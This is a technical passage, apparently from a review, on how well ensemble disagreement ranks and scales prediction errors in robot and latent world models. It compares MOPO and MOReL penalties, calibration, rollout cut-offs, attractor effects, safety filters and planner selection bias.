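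Suppose three members predict joint speeds of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, with noise estimates of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05. The MOPO penalty is 0.30, the MOReL penalty is 0.20, and the ensemble standard deviation is also about 0.20. If all three predicted 1.0 with their noise estimates unchanged, the MOReL penalty would drop to zero, the MOPO penalty would stay at 0.30, and the ensemble standard deviation would be 0.18.

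A maximum over ensemble members can increase but never decrease as members are added, so a penalty weight $\lambda$ tuned for one ensemble size may not suit another. Lu and colleagues found that the ensemble standard deviation is much more stable as the ensemble size changes. Ensemble sizes vary in practice. MOPO computes its penalty from seven models but predicts with only the best five, while MOReL uses four for both.

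### Errors in states that a policy exploits

Lu and colleagues tested the penalties on two simulated robots, the runner HalfCheetah and the one-legged jumper Hopper. The training data came from D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning with separate datasets from policies ranging in skill from random to expert.

The first protocol tests transfer by training an ensemble on one dataset and testing it on the others for the same robot. For example, a model trained on random flailing had to predict the movements of a skilled runner.

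The second protocol looks for the errors that planning actually brings out:

1. Train policies inside the learned model, with no penalty.
2. Compare each policy's predicted return with its true return, and keep the five policies that the model overrates most.
3. Roll these policies out in the model, recording the penalty at every step.
4. Load each state and action from those rollouts into the true simulator, and measure how far the model's next state was from the correct one.

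The simulator restarts from the model's own state at each step, so the measured error excludes errors from earlier steps. It is the one-step error in the states the policy visits, the kind of error the MOPO bound concerns. The table gives Spearman correlations between penalty and squared error, averaged over datasets.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploiting policies |
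|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO: largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MOReL: largest difference in means | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

On HalfCheetah, all three penalties ranked errors noticeably less accurately after a policy had exploited the model. Suppose we pick two steps at random and guess that the one with the larger ensemble standard deviation has the larger error. Under a Gaussian approximation, that guess is right about 81% of the time with a correlation of 0.82, and about 72% of the time with a correlation of 0.61. On Hopper, the rankings did not get worse after exploitation.

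It isn't clear why the robots differ. A rank correlation also falls when the errors cover a narrower range, so some of the drop may come from the sample of states rather than from worse penalties. On the other hand, the policies were trained without a penalty, so training didn't push them towards errors that the penalty misses. These figures don't cover planners that maximise a penalised reward, which does create that pressure.

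Two other measures compared the members' whole predicted distributions instead of their means or noise estimates. On HalfCheetah, their correlations with error were only between −0.02 and 0.13. So an ensemble can contain useful information that a poorly chosen formula doesn't capture.

The MOPO penalty did surprisingly well for a measure that ignores disagreement. These simulators are deterministic, so any noise a network predicts must come from its poor fit to the data, as in the derivation that Jiménez and colleagues reproduce. It was less obvious that the predicted noise would still be informative in states with no data, but here it ranked errors almost as well as disagreement did.

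The penalties ranked errors better than they estimated their size. With exploiting policies, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between ensemble variance and squared error was 0.49 on HalfCheetah and 0.55 on Hopper, so a straight line would explain only 24% to 30% of the variation in squared error. When Lu and colleagues searched automatically for the settings that gave the best policies, the best multiplier $\lambda$ for the ensemble standard deviation was about 4.5 on Hopper's random data and about 37 on its medium-quality data, with rollouts of similar length. Search noise may explain part of that gap, but the gap still suggests that a multiplier tuned on one dataset is a poor guide for another, even with the same robot.

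### Error and distance from the data

Errors in these rollouts came in spikes rather than growing steadily, and a rollout could return to accurate predictions after a spike. Lu and colleagues therefore checked how well each penalty detects the spikes. They marked the steps with the largest 10%, 5% or 1% of errors and calculated the probability that a marked step has a higher penalty than an unmarked one. For the ensemble standard deviation, this probability was between 0.90 and 0.93, where 0.5 is chance.

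They then marked the steps farthest from the training data instead, measured by straight-line distance to the nearest recorded state and action. The probability was 0.79 for the farthest 10%, 0.83 for the farthest 5% and 0.90 for the farthest 1%. The penalties followed the model's error more closely than they did distance from the data, and could be low far from any recorded state and action.

This helps a planner, because a penalty on novelty alone would also rule out unfamiliar states that the model predicts correctly. Lu and colleagues suggest that such states may partly explain why model-based methods succeed. However, the comparison relies on a measure of novelty that is crude, because a small change in one joint angle can matter more than a large change in speed.

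The ensemble standard deviation detected errors well on average but still raised many false alarms. Its average precision for spikes, the worst 1% of errors, was 0.25, meaning that only about a quarter of the flagged steps were true spikes, averaged over possible thresholds. A cut-off low enough to catch most spikes would also end many accurate rollouts.

### A walking robot and an independent check

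Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) applied a penalty of this kind to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, in *Offline Robotic World Model*. Their model, called RWM-U in later versions of the paper, extends their earlier Robotic World Model. It takes the last 32 steps as input and predicts 45 quantities, including joint positions, velocities and torques, 50 times per second of motion. Five output networks make separate predictions, and the penalty is $\lambda$ times their disagreement.

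Li and colleagues report that disagreement "closely follows the trend of the prediction error" during a long forecast. They plot the two and call the correlation strong, but give no coefficient. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards in the model but then collided with things or failed to walk. With $\lambda$ at 2 or more, the robot mostly stood still or made small movements. A value of 1 worked. They also trained a policy entirely on about an hour of recordings from the real robot and ran it on the hardware.

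So a tuned penalty can produce a useful policy on a real machine. But the workable values of $\lambda$ spanned less than a factor of four, so the method can tolerate little variation in how much ensemble disagreement understates the error.

Singh (2026), an independent researcher, measured the disagreement itself in the preprint *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*. Singh examined the trained model that Li and colleagues released and also trained new ones. Before training, the new code's losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code, so later differences should not come from a programming error. Singh divided the public data, which consist of ten 20-second recordings, into 20 non-overlapping stretches of 400 steps and treated each stretch as an independent observation.

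In the released model, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90 over forecasts of up to 100 steps, the length that Li and colleagues use to train policies. This figure pools early and late steps, and because errors tend to grow during a forecast, the step count alone would also rank the errors to some extent. Disagreement did better than the step count at every horizon from eight steps on. In a test on 70 shorter stretches, it also did better than the size of the model's predicted movement, which likewise needs no ensemble. Singh's planned test of this second comparison over the longest forecasts was inconclusive.

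The correlation of 0.90 is higher than any that Lu and colleagues found, but the test was easier. All the data came from one robot walking normally on flat ground, and no policy was being optimized in a way that could exploit the model's errors.

The table compares the size of the disagreement with the size of the errors. The first ratio compares the mean squared error with the squared error that the spread implies. The multipliers are the factors by which the spread would have to grow for 68% of errors to fall within one standard deviation, as they should for a Gaussian.

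| Ensemble of five | Stretches | Squared-error ratio, one step | Multiplier, one step | Multiplier, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 20 | 174 | 6.6 | 31 |
| Retrained, shared trunk | 4 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 13 |
| Retrained, independent members | 4 | 2.6 | not measured | not measured |

A ratio of 174 in squared units is about 13 in ordinary units. The multiplier of 6.6 is lower because it depends on typical errors, whereas squaring gives more weight to the largest ones.

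The earlier formulas for correlated errors let us estimate from these ratios how much error the members share. If the recordings contain no noise, the correlation between members' errors is about 0.99 for the released model, roughly 0.9 for the retrained members with a shared trunk, and roughly 0.7 for the independent ones. These are upper estimates, because any noise in the recordings would make the shared error look larger than it is. In an ideal ensemble the correlation would be 0.5, which for five members gives a squared-error ratio of about 1.5, so independent training came fairly close to the ideal on familiar data.

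### Five heads on one trunk

The five members of RWM-U share a recurrent network, the trunk, which condenses the recent history into one vector. Each member has its own small network, the head, which makes a prediction from that vector. Each member shares about 89% of its parameters with all the others.

The five heads share a trunk, so an error that starts there reaches all of them, which limits what they can disagree about. If the trunk produces the same vector whether a foot has a firm grip or has just begun to slip, the heads get the same input in both cases, and their disagreement can't rise when the foot slips.

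Singh tested the alternative by training complete networks from separate random starts. Across all 20 stretches, the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps improved by a factor of 1.8. But the independent ensembles also had 3.5 times as many parameters, and with the sizes matched, the comparison was too imprecise to show whether separate training helped. The argument that a shared trunk hides errors is sound, but these data don't show how much of the shortfall the trunk causes.

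The heads also predict noise, which MOPO would use as its penalty. In this model that estimate is useless. The released code draws a sample $\mu+\sigma\xi$ from each prediction and trains on its squared distance from the true value $y$. On average, that loss is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\mu+\sigma\xi-y)^2\big]=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2,$$

which is smallest at $\sigma=0$ regardless of how noisy the data are. In the released model, the predicted noise was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. Li and colleagues had read the low values as a sign that the environment has little randomness. On synthetic data with known noise, Singh found that this loss gave estimates 22 times too low, while the usual likelihood loss recovered the right level. The fault seems rare, since only one of the 13 public code repositories that Singh inspected offers such a loss, and only as an option.

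### Why the spread does not build up

In a long forecast, the released code averages the five predictions and feeds the average back as the next input. Every member then continues from the same state, so their earlier disagreement is lost. The spread at step 100 therefore reflects only one step of disagreement from a shared history, while the error accumulates over all 100 steps. In the released model, only 4.6% of outcomes at 100 steps fell within one standard deviation.

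When Singh let each ensemble member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. The ratio of average error to average spread fell from about 33 to roughly 2.4; for a calibrated Gaussian, it would be 0.80. Separate rollouts fixed most of the problem, but they can't reveal a drift that all members share.

How much this matters depends on how a planner uses the ensemble. A MOPO-style penalty applies to one step at a time, so the spread doesn't have to accumulate, and Singh treats the shortfall at one step as the real test of the penalty. Worst-case planning needs separate rollouts because it requires each member's value for the whole plan. A later version of the original paper, as Singh quotes it, describes uncertainty as "effectively propagated over long horizons", which is wrong for the averaged forecast. But during policy training, the released code follows a single member in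 each simulated copy of the robot, a procedure Singh did not test.

The shared errors also matter for methods that plan against the most pessimistic members. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, rank the members at each state and action by how much value they predict will follow. They keep the lowest few and give the lowest of these the most weight. Their proof that the result is pessimistic requires the true dynamics to be in the ensemble with high probability, which they consider easy to satisfy with good data coverage and a large pool of models. Good coverage makes models accurate, but they can still all be wrong in the same direction. In Singh's measurements, every ensemble's error was larger than its spread implied, even when predicting ordinary walking one step ahead.

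### Rescaling by horizon

In the released model, the multiplier needed to correct the spread grows from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368, so no single multiplier works across a long forecast.

Singh tried scaling the predicted spread by a separate multiplier at each horizon. Each multiplier is the 68th percentile of the ratio of error to spread at that horizon in a set of calibration recordings. When the multipliers were fitted on nine recordings and tested on the tenth, the released model's one-standard-deviation coverage was within ten percentage points of 68% at every horizon.

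Large errors remained too common. At 100 steps, two standard deviations covered 84% of outcomes instead of 95%, so outcomes fell outside the interval about three times as often as they should have. That part of the distribution matters most when a planner is meant to avoid rare disasters.

No file documents the released model's training data, so it may have trained on these same recordings. For Singh's own models, tested on recordings they had never seen, the multipliers gave acceptable coverage in 72 of 180 separate checks. Yet the pooled coverage at 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly on target, because intervals that were too wide in some recordings offset intervals that were too narrow in others.

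Rescaling also leaves the ranking of states by spread unchanged within each horizon. Two states at step 50 with the same spread get the same multiplier, even if one has ten times the error. The calibration data also came from the gait the model was trained on. The image tests in Gustafsson and colleagues showed that intervals adjusted on familiar data can quickly lose coverage after a shift, and a policy that leaves the familiar gait would cause such a shift.

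Singh's evidence is careful but covers only one robot, one gait and one small dataset. Singh trained no policy, so how much the wrong scale would harm a planner is unknown. The ratios of 7.6 and 2.6 come from only four stretches, too few for any statistical test to settle a comparison. The released model behind the ratio of 174 may not be typical. When Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, ran it on their own simulated data from the same type of robot, it predicted no better than a constant guess at the average state. They report its error on that data but not the disagreement among its members, which would have directly tested whether disagreement grows when the predictions fail.

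### Cutting rollouts short

Disagreement that ranks errors well but gets their size wrong seems better suited to a cut-off like MOReL's than to a penalty.

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the MOReL measure to stop rollouts where two ensemble members differ too much. The method perturbs the model's predictions to make a policy more robust, which pushes rollouts away from the data.

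Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, set the threshold from the training data. They compute the disagreement of 100 models on every recorded state and action, and choose a percentile of those values. At the 100th percentile, a rollout stops only when disagreement exceeds anything in the records. Average scores on 12 D4RL walking and running datasets, where 100 is roughly expert level, were as follows:

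| Percentile used as threshold | 90th | 99th | 99.9th | 100th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 22.5 | 45.1 | 69.6 | 80.1 |

The most permissive threshold did best by far, which looks odd if disagreement marks dangerous predictions. The explanation lies in what happens after the cut. Beyond the last predicted step, the algorithm relies on a learned estimate $Q$ of all later rewards, so the value of a rollout of $H$ steps is

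$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j \hat r_{t+j+1}+\gamma^H Q.$$

This estimate tends to be too optimistic. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, its weight is 0.95 after five steps but 0.08 after 250. Stopping early therefore replaces the model's errors with those of $Q$, which were worse in these experiments. With the permissive threshold, rollouts often ran for 64 to 512 steps.

Ni and colleagues also found that smaller ensembles did worse, averaging 65.9 with five members and 71.6 with 20. Adding a small penalty for disagreement barely changed the average score, but there were large exceptions. On one Hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106, which suggests that harmful predictions had remained below the threshold. In a set of maze tasks, even a small penalty cut the average score from 43 to 5. A threshold and a penalty based on the same disagreement can therefore have very different effects,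 and which works better depends on the data.

Zymla and colleagues applied a cut-off earlier, while training the world model itself. Training on long forecasts is wasteful when the model is still inaccurate, so their method ends a forecast once average disagreement in the batch passes a threshold. Forecasts grow longer as the model improves. On the ANYmal data, the method matched the accuracy of a fixed 32-step schedule with 72% less rollout computation. In a separate experiment with policies, they confirmed Li and colleagues' finding that a larger disagreement penalty narrowed the gap between reward in the model and in the simulator.

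They then recorded the forecast lengths that the cut-off had produced and trained new models on the same schedule without consulting disagreement, and these models were just as accurate. Disagreement had helped find a good schedule, but its value at any particular moment did not improve accuracy. The same doubt applies to the results of Ni and colleagues, because changing their threshold also changed rollout length. A fair test would compare rollouts stopped by the cut-off with rollouts of the same lengths stopped at random places.

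## Measurements in latent and video world models

A world model that receives camera images instead of joint angles has to form its own representation of the scene before it can predict anything. The members of the walking-robot ensembles predicted quantities that sensors or a simulator also report, so their errors had units such as metres or radians. In a latent world model, ensemble members predict values that exist only inside the model, and they can agree on those values while being wrong about the robot.

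### Disagreement inside a learned representation

The Dreamer family of agents uses a design called the recurrent state space model (RSSM), which Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, describe and test. One network, the encoder, takes the previous latent state, the last action and the new image, and infers the current latent state $z_t$. A second network, the transition model, has to predict the same state without the image. Two more networks reconstruct the image $o_t$ and the reward $r_t$ from $z_t$. Leaving out the model's memory of earlier steps, training maximises the sum over time of

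$$\mathbb E\big[\log p(o_t\mid z_t)+\log p(r_t\mid z_t)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big).$$

The first two terms favour latent states that preserve the image and the reward. The last term penalises the gap between the state inferred with the image, $q$, and the state predicted without it, $p$.

That gap can shrink because the transition model gets better at predicting the encoded state, or because the encoder drops details that are hard to predict. Image reconstruction limits how much the encoder can drop, but losing a detail that covers only a few pixels, such as a small ball, adds little to the reconstruction error.

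After training, the agent plans or learns with blind rollouts, which come from the transition model alone and get no images after the start. Researchers often measure uncertainty by adding a small ensemble to one finished world model. Each member predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, and the spread of these predictions is the disagreement. Zidan and colleagues describe the agent Plan2Explore, which uses this disagreement as a reward for exploring. A misleading signal mostly wastes this agent's time, because it visits the states where members disagree and records what happens there, whereas a planner that relies on a misleading signal acts on a wrong prediction.

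Members of such an ensemble share even more than the five heads on one trunk that Singh examined, because a single encoder produces both their inputs and their targets. If the encoder drops a distinction, the members can't disagree about it, even with more training data.

### Right about the next step, wrong about the robot

Disagreement can also miss errors when the encoder is perfect, because it is measured only one step at a time. Suppose a robot trips and falls, but the model predicts that it recovers its stride. The next latent state then describes ordinary running. The ensemble members were trained on thousands of running states, so they agree on what comes next, and their predictions would be right if the robot were still running.

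Disagreement can shrink while error grows, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the fallen robot stays at a distance of 8 from the familiar states, while the model's predicted state moves halfway back to them at every step. Suppose also that disagreement is a tenth of the predicted state's distance from the familiar states.

| Step | Distance in the model | Disagreement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
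| 0 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 7.75 |

The correlation between disagreement and error along this rollout is exactly −1. If the predicted distance doubled at every step instead of halving, both would grow. Disagreement can therefore rise or fall as error accumulates, depending on which states the model wrongly predicts.

### Fifty-step rollouts in Dreamer-type models

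Berger and colleagues looked for this separation in four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and controlling a running cheetah, a hopping robot and a running walker. For each task, they trained five agents with the original RSSM and five with a version that had categorical latent states like those in later Dreamer agents, but none of those agents' other changes. The five agents in each group started from different random seeds, and each trained for a million environment steps. They measured disagreement among five small predictors.

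To compare latent states with physical ones, they trained an extra decoder that recovers the body's state from the latent state. The decoder had a negligible effect on the agents' performance. They ran each trained policy inside its model for 50 steps, replayed the same actions in the simulator from the same start, and measured the average absolute difference in body position between the two. For each task and seed, they used ten familiar and ten unfamiliar starting states, with ten rollouts from each.

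From unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level of the familiar starts, while the error in body position kept growing. From familiar starts, the error also grew, but disagreement stayed low throughout. The second result is worse for a planner because disagreement never indicated the error. When the model received a new image before every prediction, its predicted body positions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones, so a faulty decoder probably isn't the main cause of the growing error.

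The way Berger and colleagues chose the starts weakens part of this evidence. They took the unfamiliar starts from the states with the highest disagreement and the familiar ones from the states with the lowest. This guaranteed the high initial disagreement, and disagreement would have fallen somewhat even if it were mostly noise, since extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But the model's errors in body position were initially larger from the unfamiliar starts, so the disagreement did reflect a real problem. A return to ordinary values also can't explain why disagreement stayed low while the error grew.

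Legged bodies also magnify small mistakes. If the simulated foot lands slightly late, replaying the remaining actions can make the body stumble, so some of the error would appear even with an excellent model. Singh's separate rollouts, in which each ensemble member continues from its own predictions, could show some of this growth. Berger and colleagues measured only one-step disagreement, so their results don't show whether separate rollouts would help. Separate rollouts wouldn't help if every member drifted back to the same familiar states.

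Across 5,000 blind rollouts per setting, the models also consistently predicted more reward than the simulator gave for the same actions. Their predictions were accurate when they received new images at every step. Berger and colleagues suggest that the rollouts drift towards states where the agent performs well. A simpler explanation could account for at least part of the excess. The policies had been trained to maximise predicted reward in these same models, and that selection favours overestimates. Testing the models on action sequences that had not been optimised in them would help separate the two explanations.

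### The attractor account

Berger and colleagues propose that familiar regions of the latent space act as attractors. The transition model learns to output states that resemble encoded training images. When a rollout starts somewhere unusual, the next prediction therefore tends to land closer to familiar states, whatever the real body does, and disagreement drops.

Their evidence for this mechanism is visual. They compressed the latent states of the best-performing agent on each task to two dimensions and drew arrows showing how the states move in one step. A rollout from an unfamiliar start joined the main flow of arrows. But when an ensemble predicted physical states for a similar cheetah, the unfamiliar rollout became unstable and disagreement stayed high. Plots for the other tasks resembled the first plot.

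They caution that this analysis is qualitative and call its results "observations rather than definitive findings". The caution is appropriate because a latent state in the original RSSM has 230 dimensions, so two paths can overlap on a two-dimensional plot but be far apart in the full space. The physical-state ensemble also came from a different simulated environment and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the latent representation.

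Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that makes the mechanism more plausible. They trained a world model on images of a small car that never entered a forbidden rectangle. When a rollout drove the car into the rectangle, the model's next prediction moved it straight to a safe place, reproducing one of the training images.

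How much an attractor harms a planner depends on how the planner uses disagreement. A rule that gives more weight to steps with lower disagreement would give the most weight to the last steps, where the error is largest. MOReL's cut-off would do better after an unfamiliar start, because it ends the rollout the first time disagreement is high. MOPO adds up its penalties, so early disagreement still lowers the total, but the false rewards that follow may outweigh it. The theoretical penalty multiplier is large enough to prevent this, but the hand-tuned ones are far smaller. None of these rules helps when disagreement is low from the beginning, as it was from the familiar starts.

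Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, carry doubt forward explicitly. Their model gives each transition a doubt

$$u=\frac{W}{W+S},$$

where $S$ is the amount of evidence the network outputs for that transition and $W$ is a fixed prior weight. Training pushes the evidence towards zero except where recorded transitions support it. The trust in a step is roughly the product of $1-u$ over every step up to that point. If the first transition has a doubt of 0.5, no later step can have a trust above about 0.5, even if the rollout returns to familiar states.

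In one of their tests, an alarm based on this doubt went off before each of 20 falls, while one based on the entropy of the model's predictions never did. In a navigation example, using trust to choose actions cut the steps to the goal from 362 to 190. But carrying doubt forward helps only if some step raises it. If every transition looks well supported, the product stays close to 1 while small errors add up. Likewise, their error bound gets tighter only where doubt comes before the error.

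### When the actions change

Disagreement between predictors can be a weaker warning of error when actions are unfamiliar, even over a few steps. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) compared the disagreement among five predictors with the error in their predicted image features. The predictors were trained from different seeds on a simulated cheetah and used the same frozen, pretrained image network. Vakalis calls this family of models PreJEPA.

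The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 with actions from a trained policy, but 0.027 with random actions (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080). Under the Gaussian approximation used earlier, the prediction with more disagreement out of two would have the larger error about 74% of the time with the trained policy's actions and 51% with random actions, which is close to chance. The physical-state ensembles that Lu and colleagues tested kept correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 even in states reached by policies that exploited them.

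Random actions are a realistic test for planners that choose among random action sequences. Such a planner would compare plans for which disagreement carried almost no information about the error.

A follow-up experiment varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, with four levels of departure from the training data for each. The ranking got worse as either one departed further, so disagreement may not be informative when a plan contains unfamiliar actions, even if the starting scene is familiar. Vakalis couldn't determine whether the two kinds of departure made each other's effects worse.

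Some of these results resemble the attractor account of Berger and colleagues. When the predictors started from one state and followed different action sequences, their predicted futures spread out less than the real ones. The predictions also moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories in all ten combinations of predictor and action type. But Vakalis had specified a joint test of the attractor pattern in advance, and the study did not establish the joint pattern, so Vakalis doesn't use the attractor account to explain these models. The separate results suggest that the mechanism may also occur in this different kind of latent model, but they don't prove it.

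The 0.678 and 0.027 are based on errors in image features, which can hide errors in the part that matters for a task. Vakalis showed this with three models from another family, LeWorldModel. Over five steps, the predicted change in features due to an action pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the predicted change that determined the body's speed was almost at right angles to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Assuming that the action had no effect on speed would have been more accurate. In such a case, the members of an ensemble could agree closely on most features and reveal little about speed. PreJEPA didn't show such a severe distortion, so latent models don't always fail this way.

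### Adding distance from the data

If disagreement fails far from the training data, adding a measure of that distance might help. Vakalis defined a support-aware score that gives equal weight to disagreement, expressed as a percentile, and distance from the training data in feature space. On PreJEPA, where Vakalis developed it, the score raised the overall rank correlation with error by 0.024.

Vakalis then froze the formula and applied it to six models that had not been used to design it. The first three were TD-MPC2 models, and the other three were LeWorldModels tested on new environments. The table gives rank correlations with error.

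| Held-out models | Disagreement alone | Support-aware score | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

The combined score made the ranking slightly worse both times, and the 95% intervals for the decline excluded zero. This is probably because it gave half the weight to a much weaker signal. Lu and colleagues likewise found that penalties followed error more closely than they followed distance. Vakalis tested only one formula on one task, so a better combination may exist. Anyone who tunes one on a single family of models should check it again before using it on another.

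The correlations of 0.776 and, under random actions, 0.027 come from different models, which may be enough to explain the gap. The higher figure also pools cases across all the familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so it could be high even if disagreement separates easy conditions from hard ones but fails to rank the cases within a hard condition. A planner comparing similar plans from one starting state needs the ranking within a condition.

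### Safety filters that use disagreement

Seo and colleagues report more favourable results with a safety filter, which checks each action a robot's controller proposes and replaces it if it might lead to failure. Their filter uses a latent world model to check for failures. Besides the known kinds of failure, it treats any transition with too much ensemble disagreement as a failure.

Disagreement is measured as the entropy of the members' pooled prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. A difference of 0.1 between two members adds little to this measure if both predict noise of 1, but a lot if both predict noise of 0.01. The alarm threshold is set with conformal prediction, which chooses a cut-off from held-out examples. Because these examples all come from familiar trajectories, the guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but not how many wrong predictions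 fall below the threshold.

The filter gives each state a safety value that depends on the worst moment along the path ahead. In the example of the car that jumps to safety, if the jump itself causes disagreement, the path counts as unsafe even though every later state looks harmless. Disagreement therefore needs to rise only when the prediction first diverges from reality, and doesn't have to track the error after that.

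In one car experiment, the world model was trained without any unsafe states. The filter correctly identified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. A detector that checked only whether the predicted latent state looked familiar identified 56% of the unsafe ones. Wrong predictions often look familiar, as expected from the attractor account, and checking the transition catches many that are missed when only the predicted state is checked. When Seo and colleagues raised the filter's threshold by 0.3, however, it identified only 43% of the unsafe states.

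A harder test used simulated camera images of a robot arm pulling the middle block out of a stack of three. They ran it from 1,000 random starts with each filter:

| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and predicted noise | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| Known failures and variance of mean predictions | 18% | 28% | 51% |
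| Known failures and the entropy measure | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Adding the entropy measure of disagreement to the filter cut failures from 30% to 20%. Some of that drop might be because the filter replaced more actions, but the filter based on predicted noise intervened about as often and had more failures. Using the variance of the members' mean predictions led to the fewest failures, but the robot ran out of time in more than a quarter of the trials. In a Jenga test on a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. Their filter prevented more of the collapses than one that didn't use disagreement.

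These experiments show that using one-step disagreement can make a robot safer, as measured by what actually happened to the blocks. They don't compare disagreement with error accumulated over a long rollout, so they are compatible with the fifty-step results. The filter could still miss a slow drift in which each transition looks familiar. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a familiar transition can be wrong, and that their ensemble, which they train separately from the world model, may not reflect the world model's uncertainty.

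### Confidence in predicted video

Some world models predict video directly from a robot's actions. These models can have billions of parameters, so an ensemble of them takes a lot of compute. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, instead train a small extra network. Their method, C3, predicts the probability $q$ that the error in each small patch of the video is below a chosen limit. In one version, training minimises $(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the error is below the limit and 0 if it isn't. The average loss is smallest when $q$ equals the true probability.

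C3 learns from the video model's errors, so it can detect mistakes that every member of an ensemble would share, at least in situations like those in its training videos. In other situations, its confidence estimates are extrapolations, and Mei and colleagues state that their theoretical guarantee doesn't cover those situations.

They tested it there on 50 recordings of a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, ten for each of five kinds of change: new background objects, different lighting, more clutter, new target objects or arrangements, and a gripper disguised with things such as towels and toys. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.10, and the largest was 0.17. A model trained on another robot dataset had an average gap of 0.07 on that dataset's ordinary test split. The confidence estimates therefore remained well calibrated in scenes that looked unfamiliar.

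It is less clear how well these uncertainty estimates would work if the physics changed. Mei and colleagues chose gripper attachments that did not noticeably alter the robot's dynamics, and lighting doesn't affect how a block falls. A planner may face the opposite problem, where a scene looks familiar but an action has an unexpected effect.

A network can also have a small calibration gap and still rank patches poorly by their likely error. If 90% of patches are accurate and a network assigns 90% confidence to every patch, the gap is zero, but the confidence scores are the same for accurate and inaccurate patches. C3 does better, but its confidence had a modest correlation with error, between −0.13 and −0.37 on familiar videos from the main dataset. The correlation should be negative because confidence should fall as error rises. Mei and colleagues also generated several videos from the same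 model and used the spread among them as a substitute for ensemble disagreement. This spread had a correlation of 0.42 with error, slightly stronger than C3's −0.36 in the same comparison.

C3 does face accumulated error. The model generates a whole video from the first frame and the full list of actions, so mistakes in early frames can affect later ones. But the reported gap pools all frames, so it could hide a larger gap near the end. Mei and colleagues warn that, with only a short history as input, the method can lose track of uncertain patches as a video goes on. That would resemble the forgetting in the Dreamer-type models.

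*How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, estimates uncertainty only from repeated generation. Its method turns a text prompt into ten more detailed prompts and generates ten videos from each. It estimates how vague the original prompt was from the variation among the detailed prompts, and epistemic uncertainty from the variation among videos generated from the same detailed prompt. Total uncertainty was higher for less accurate videos on two datasets, although on one of them the relationship was not statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

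That study involved no robot actions, so it offers little direct evidence about planning, but its opening example shows a limit of repeated generation. When asked for a video of a man called Jeff Einstein walking on a beach, the model generated one of Albert Einstein. If it did so ten times out of ten, the videos would hardly vary and the method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be low. Generating more videos from the same weights wouldn't expose the mistake.

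## Experiments in which a planner searches for plans that all models favour

Correlations between disagreement and error summarise many predictions, but a planner acts only on the plan with the best score. Even when the score rewards agreement, every model in the ensemble can overestimate how well that plan will work.

### A good correlation and a bad choice

Suppose three members score eight plans:

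| Plan | True value | Members' predictions | Lowest | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6.0, 6.1, 6.2 | 6.0 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| B | 7 | 6.7, 7.2, 7.7 | 6.7 | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| C | 5 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| D | 6 | 5.5, 7.0, 8.5 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| E | 4 | 3.5, 5.5, 7.5 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| F | −3 | −4, 6, 16 | −4 | 8.2 | 9 |
| G | −4 | −6, 6, 18 | −6 | 9.8 | 10 |
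| H | 0 | 7.8, 8.0, 8.2 | 7.8 | 0.16 | 8 |

Disagreement ranks these errors well, with only H out of order. The Spearman correlation is 0.76, within the range that Lu, Ball and colleagues found when they replayed policies that had exploited a model. Seven of the eight plans also earn at least as much as their lowest prediction. But worst-case planning picks H, whose lowest prediction is the highest of the eight, and earns 0. Without H, it would have picked B, the best plan, and earned 7.

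Penalising disagreement does little better. H keeps the highest penalised score until $\lambda$ passes about 23, and the planner then switches to A only because A has the least disagreement.

A planner that searches more is more likely to find a plan like H, even if such plans are so rare that they barely change the correlation over the whole pool.

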